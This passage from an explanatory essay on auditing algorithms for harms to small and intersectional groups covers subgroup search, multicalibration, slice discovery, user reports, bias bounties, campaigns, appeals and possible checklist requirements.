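To judge whether ritual or weak measurement better explains a missed harm, we can ask whether the organisation could have found it with reasonable effort. Ritual explains little in the Amsterdam and Anterior cases. Amsterdam's developers seem to have sincerely wanted a fair welfare model, but they didn't notice that their correction had made things worse for parents. Anterior openly reported that its evidence on race was inconclusive.

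The ritual argument explains more when the affected group is large and the test is cheap. The companies named in *Gender Shades* could have run such a test themselves, so a shortage of data can't be the reason their software went on sale with those error rates. They may not have thought to look, but they also had little incentive to. New York's rules let auditors combine results from different jobs even when each job has enough applicants to be reported separately. Statistical limits don't explain that gap, whatever the reasons for the rule.

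Weak measurement usually explains missed harms to very small groups better than motives do, since even an independent and determined auditor will often miss a serious disparity. Motives matter more in explaining why organisations don't collect better evidence when they could, and why they present an inconclusive result as a pass, as in the New York hiring audits labelled "passed" despite missing most applicants' demographic data.

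Meyer and Rowan's own theory suggests that weak measurement makes ritual more likely, because they thought organisations relied most on ceremony where outsiders had difficulty judging the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, for example, but it is much harder to judge what a school has taught. Similarly, anyone with access to face-analysis software and labelled photographs can count its mistakes. A hiring tool's effect on deaf applicants is harder to judge, because few people have the records to measure it and each employer may see only a handful of cases. Audits of that tool could remain ceremonial even if nobody intended them to be.

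A regulator could test which of the two explanations is right by paying for the missing evidence. It could recruit enough deaf applicants to test several hiring tools, give each vendor its results privately, and retest the tools a year later. If most vendors fixed the faults without publicity or the threat of a fine, lack of information was the main obstacle. If they fixed them only after the regulator publicly named the vendors, better measurement alone would not have protected the applicants.

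## Methods that find what checklists miss

A regulator can recruit deaf applicants to test a hiring tool only after someone suspects that the tool might fail them. Many edge-case harms go unnoticed because nobody suspects them. Software can search records for groups that fare badly without anyone naming those groups first, and people affected by a system can report harms that don't appear in any test data.

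### Searching combinations of characteristics

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a tool that accepts every Black man and white woman and rejects every Black woman and white man. If these four groups are the same size, the tool accepts half of men, half of women, half of Black people and half of white people. An audit that checks sex and race separately would find equal acceptance rates. The researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen unintentionally.

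Checking four combinations by hand is easy, but the number grows very quickly. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, each of which a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3²⁰ possible groups, or about 3.5 billion. Kearns and colleagues therefore use software to look for the group that the tool treats worst. They measure the unfairness to a group *g* as

α(*g*) × β(*g*)

where α is the group's share of the population and β is the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. For Black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. A tool passes if no group exceeds a chosen tolerance. The search covers only groups that a fairly simple rule can describe. Without that limit every imperfect tool would fail, because the people it got wrong would themselves count as a group.

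Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is essentially equivalent to predicting the tool's decisions from protected characteristics alone. For example, if the rule "Black men and white women" predicts who gets accepted, then the tool is treating those people differently. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can solve the prediction problem in every case, so no fast audit is certain to find every violation. But ordinary machine learning methods often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case.

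The same search can help train a fairer model. In each round, one program finds the group to which the models built so far are least fair, and another builds a new model that balances accuracy against the gaps found so far. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this on four datasets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. On three of them, models trained to be fair on each characteristic separately were much less fair to subgroups than models trained with the search.

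For one dataset of 1,994 US communities, the models predicted which had high rates of violent crime. The largest unfairness the search could find fell from 0.026 to under 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. That is a substantial increase, though on another dataset the error rate rose by only 2 percentage points. The researchers measured these results on the training data, so the models might do worse on new cases.

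Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that a larger gap may still exist when the search finds nothing. The search also needs a record of each characteristic. The measure multiplies the gap by the group's size, so a tool can pass however badly it treats a very small group, a weakness that Himmelreich and colleagues criticised in such measures. Kearns and colleagues included the weighting because small groups provide too little data, but it makes the search much better at finding overlooked combinations of common characteristics than at finding people with rare characteristics.

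### Correcting predictions in a loop

Many systems estimate a probability, such as the chance that someone will repay a loan. Suppose a lender gives all 1,000 members of a community a 40% chance of repaying, and 400 repay. The prediction is calibrated for the community as a whole. But 300 members have steady jobs, and 240 of them (80%) repay, compared with 160 of the other 700 (23%). The lender has rated the members with steady jobs as much worse risks than they are as a group.

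*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. It requires predictions at each level of predicted risk to match the average outcome, within a tolerance, for every sufficiently large group that a chosen type of rule can identify.

A program can meet this standard by repeatedly finding a group whose average outcome differs too much from the prediction and moving the group's predictions towards that outcome. In the example, it would raise the prediction for people with steady jobs to 80% and lower it for the rest. It must repeat the search because groups overlap, and correcting the predictions for one can worsen those for another. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that these corrections need not make the predictions less accurate overall.

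Meta uses a version of this method on a large scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the company's engineers struggled to say which groups to protect, so the paper's software needs only a list of characteristics, such as age and country, to find the badly predicted groups. On 11 public datasets, it reduced a measure of the worst miscalibration in any group by an average of 56%.

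Meta now uses the software on hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, it beat the company's usual correction 24 times. But those tests measured the overall quality of the predictions, so they don't show whether predictions improved for any small group. By default, each final branch of the software's decision trees must contain at least 160 examples, so it will rarely learn a separate correction for a group of 20.

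The loop also depends on the outcome the organisation records. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so correcting its cost predictions would have done little for Black patients whose costs understated their needs.

### Clustering errors without labels

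Organisations often have no record of the characteristic that matters. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that under 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States came with information on race or ethnicity. Slice discovery doesn't need this information. The software converts each image or text into a list of numbers that summarises its content, then clusters examples that have similar content and on which the model behaves similarly. A person inspects each cluster, or slice, and tries to work out what its members have in common.

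Bissoto and colleagues tested this on a model for detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information, such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray. The software then sorted the 22,281 test images into 15 groups without using that information, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%.

In one of these groups, which had a high proportion of heavier men, the model caught only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Its accuracy there was 89%, slightly above its overall average, because most people in the group had normal hearts. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have thought the model worked well for this group.

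The 61% accuracy in this group is less surprising given that the software clustered images partly by the model's own predictions. The model had predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone in the group, so it was bound to catch nearly all the real cases and raise many false alarms. Still, a doctor would want to know that about two in five of these predictions were wrong.

Some of the other groups remained unexplained. Two had similar recorded characteristics, including tubes and other medical devices visible in the images, but the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. A hospital can't easily warn patients about a group it can't describe. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same objection to the method in general, arguing that the groups it finds may mean nothing to a clinician.

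Even when people can describe a slice, they may be wrong about why the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people slices from two leading tools and asked them to describe where an object detection model did badly. The researchers then checked each description against new images. People gave more correct descriptions when shown these slices than when shown a random selection of errors. But a description that fitted most of the images in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few, and different people often described the same slice differently.

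If engineers see a slice full of snowy stop signs and conclude that snow is the problem, they may spend months collecting winter photographs when the real cause is the camera angle. They therefore need to test the explanation on new examples, which someone may have to create if the situation is rare.

The tools are becoming cheaper and easier to apply. *Domino* (2022) needs only a model's outputs, so outside auditors could use it on a product whose code they can't see. In tests on software that detects toxic comments, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) matched the results of full labelling when people labelled as few as 2% of the examples.

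It is harder to judge how well such tools find failures nobody knows about. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a newer tool, was scored, for instance, on how well it recovered failing groups its developers had already identified. The method also needs several examples of a failure. The smallest group in the X-ray study had 223 images. A person like Treviranus's friend Adam, who pushes his wheelchair backwards, would probably be grouped into a larger cluster or be missing from the data.

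### Reports from everyday use

A system in public use handles far more situations than any test covers. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses. A test with 10,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of including it. If people use the system 50 million times a month, the fault will occur about 500 times, and even if only 2% of those affected complain, the developer will get about ten reports a month.

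*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines how users investigate such faults themselves. Typically, someone notices a fault and tells others, who suggest explanations and run their own tests. Sometimes the company then fixes the problem. For example, a researcher posted a picture on Twitter to show that Zoom's software had erased a Black colleague from a video call. Twitter's software cropped the picture so that only the researcher, who is white, was visible. Other users tried more pictures and built on each other's results.

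Twitter said it had tested the cropping software for bias before using it, but users were posting pictures in ways the company hadn't anticipated. Auditors may also lack the experience to recognise a fault. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in software that writes captions for images. The team learned only after launch that the software called mosques and synagogues "churches". Someone who worships at a mosque would notice that mistake immediately.

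Twitter later published the cropping code and held a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding harmful behaviour, to look for more faults. The 2021 contest offered a first prize of $3,500. The winner showed that the software favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned, and the runner-up reported that it tended to crop out elderly and disabled people. The contest produced useful findings for a small sum, but Twitter had already begun to abandon the software, so it is poor evidence that bounties lead to repairs. Most companies don't publish their code. Bounties also reward people who can write a technical entry, and most entrants get nothing.

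### Whose reports go missing

People can't report software they don't know about. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. Consumer products were abandoned more quickly than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Pittsburgh, for example, tried out predictive policing software for more than a year before the public learned of it. Even a rejected job applicant who knows that the employer uses software may have no way to compare the result with anyone else's.

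Complaints also get unequal attention. Zoom didn't respond to complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin until one post went viral. Users who have few followers, or who can't use the complaint form because of the fault they want to report, may never get an answer. Others may not complain because they depend on the organisation for benefits or fear drawing its attention.

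Incident databases collect reports of harm from many systems. These reports would otherwise be scattered across news stories and court files. Johnson and colleagues searched three of the databases and found that American cases dominated those whose reports come from the public. They think they missed some cases because they searched in English. A developer can learn about a type of failure from an incident database, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

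Counting reports can also hide harms to small groups, as averages do. If a fault locks out all 200 of a system's users with a certain disability, and a minor bug annoys a million people, the minor bug will get far more complaints. A developer who wants to catch edge-case harms has to sort reports by severity and read the unusual ones individually.

### Testing with the people affected

Affected people can also test a system deliberately, sometimes before launch. When Missouri planned to use an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care, a coalition of legal aid organisations and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate its effects. The nurses filled out assessments for 1,200 patients, and the coalition used these to estimate what the algorithm would decide for them. The coalition could do this because the state had made its plans public. The assessments covered the kind of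 people the state would assess, many of them disabled or chronically ill, and many outside auditors cannot get such data.

In Spain, police use software to estimate the danger women face from violent partners. The nonprofit Eticas interviewed women by phone about their experiences of the assessment. According to Johnson and colleagues, the software underestimated the risk from some perpetrators, and women went without protection they needed. Interviews can reveal problems that police records don't contain, such as a question a frightened woman misunderstood. But interviews can't include the women who were killed or measure how often the software is wrong.

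In both cases, professionals organised the work and affected people supplied much of the evidence. Professionals who know an affected person can also think of tests that others would miss. For example, one vehicle model failed to recognise a researcher's friend travelling backwards in her wheelchair.

A serious objection is that this shifts work onto the people who have already been harmed. They must describe painful experiences, learn how the system works and persuade its owner to listen, while the developer gets free testing. The obvious remedy is to pay them and give them some control over what gets tested, though payment alone may not be enough. Shen and colleagues point out that hired testers often don't resemble a system's users, and that they do tasks someone else designed, outside everyday life. A company could also pay the same five disabled testers every year and treat their approval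 as proof that the product works for all disabled people.

### How harmful systems came to be abandoned

A harm can continue after it has been found. In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. One of these people wrote to the state asking it to turn off the algorithm and return to human assessments. Nobody in the state government could explain the cut. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a lawsuit.

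Johnson and colleagues found that campaigns like this one tended to pass through six phases, though not always in order. People discover the system or its harms, gather evidence, spread the word, and argue with the owner. The owner or a higher authority then decides what to do, and if the system ends, people still have to deal with its effects. Of the 40 systems, 24 had been abandoned somewhere. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so this 60% share is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed.

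Most owners that abandoned a system did so by choice, often after publicity. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon stopped using a tool that had screened reports of child abuse for four years. Complaints that companies settled privately were much less likely to lead to a change. Some owners denied the harm at first. When a user posted harmful advice from a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, a senior official accused her of lying but later retracted the accusation, and the association shut the chatbot down.

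Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop using a system, but they took years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose benefits an algorithm had cut spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time, roughly one lawyer's full-time work for a year. A small group without a legal charity's help would struggle to bring such a case.

Stopping a system rarely undid the damage. Most owners did not reconsider past decisions, so rejected job applicants, for example, apparently stayed rejected. But Idaho restored the original care budgets under a settlement, and British exam boards replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned. Arkansas paid a $460,000 settlement shared by three people, while hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing. The organisation that had developed the algorithm did not contribute. The vendor may also keep selling the product elsewhere.

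### Appeals as a way to detect single cases

The right to contest a decision works even for someone who belongs to no recognisable group. European data protection law gives people this right for some fully automated decisions. A person can appeal without proving that the software is biased. She can say that it classified her wheelchair as furniture or scored her slow typing as a lack of knowledge, and a human with the authority to overrule the software can check.

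An appeal tests the system only if someone records the reason for the mistake and looks for similar ones. If officials in Arkansas had quietly restored one person's hours, that person would have been better off and nobody else would have known. An organisation that reverses a decision should find the other people whose records share the feature that caused the mistake, and recheck their cases even if they never complained.

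Appeals still don't accurately reflect who is harmed. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and 20 of them appeal in the first group but only two in the second. The organisation receives ten times as many valid appeals from the first group, although the harm was equal. People in the second group may have less time, less money or worse access to the appeal form. Staff could partly correct for this by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Like Amsterdam's live pilot, such a sample would show what the system does to real applicants, but it would contain few people from any very small group.

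### What a checklist could require

Checklists could include these methods if their fields required evidence of a search and a record of what happened afterwards. The table gives four possible requirements.

| Requirement | What the organisation records | How it could become a formality | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for failing groups | The method, the characteristics and situations searched, the smallest group it could detect, and the worst result | Searching only groups expected to pass | Researchers have tested the search methods on real data, but apparently not a rule that requires them |
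| Name the untested groups | Each relevant group left out, and why | A general warning that performance may vary | Some model cards do this; its effect on harm is unmeasured |
| Keep an appeals and complaints record | Number, reasons, outcomes, and similar past cases rechecked | An appeal route that few people can find or use | The voluntary Canadian accessibility standard includes a similar registry but is too new to judge |
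| Act on findings | Who is responsible, the deadline, the repair or withdrawal, and a new test | Closing a finding without retesting | Indirect: the research on US employers' hiring goals under government oversight |

The search would usually be the cheapest of the four methods for an organisation that already has suitable data, because software does most of the searching. A good appeals process costs much more, since people have to read each case, but it is the only one of the four that directly helps the person who was harmed.

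The threshold at which an organisation must act should depend on the kind of evidence. If a vehicle would drive into a wheelchair user, one confirmed case should be enough, because engineers can reproduce the failure and its consequences are severe. A selection rate based on seven people out of 20 should lead to more testing before anyone withdraws the tool. If the checklist required statistical significance in both cases, the organisation could leave the vehicle's fault unfixed until several people had been hit.

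This duty could also discourage organisations from looking for faults, because a company that must repair every fault it finds has a reason to search few groups and make it hard to complain. A regulator could reduce that incentive by setting a minimum search, checking a sample of complaints itself, and being more lenient about faults the company reports first. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on AI systems.
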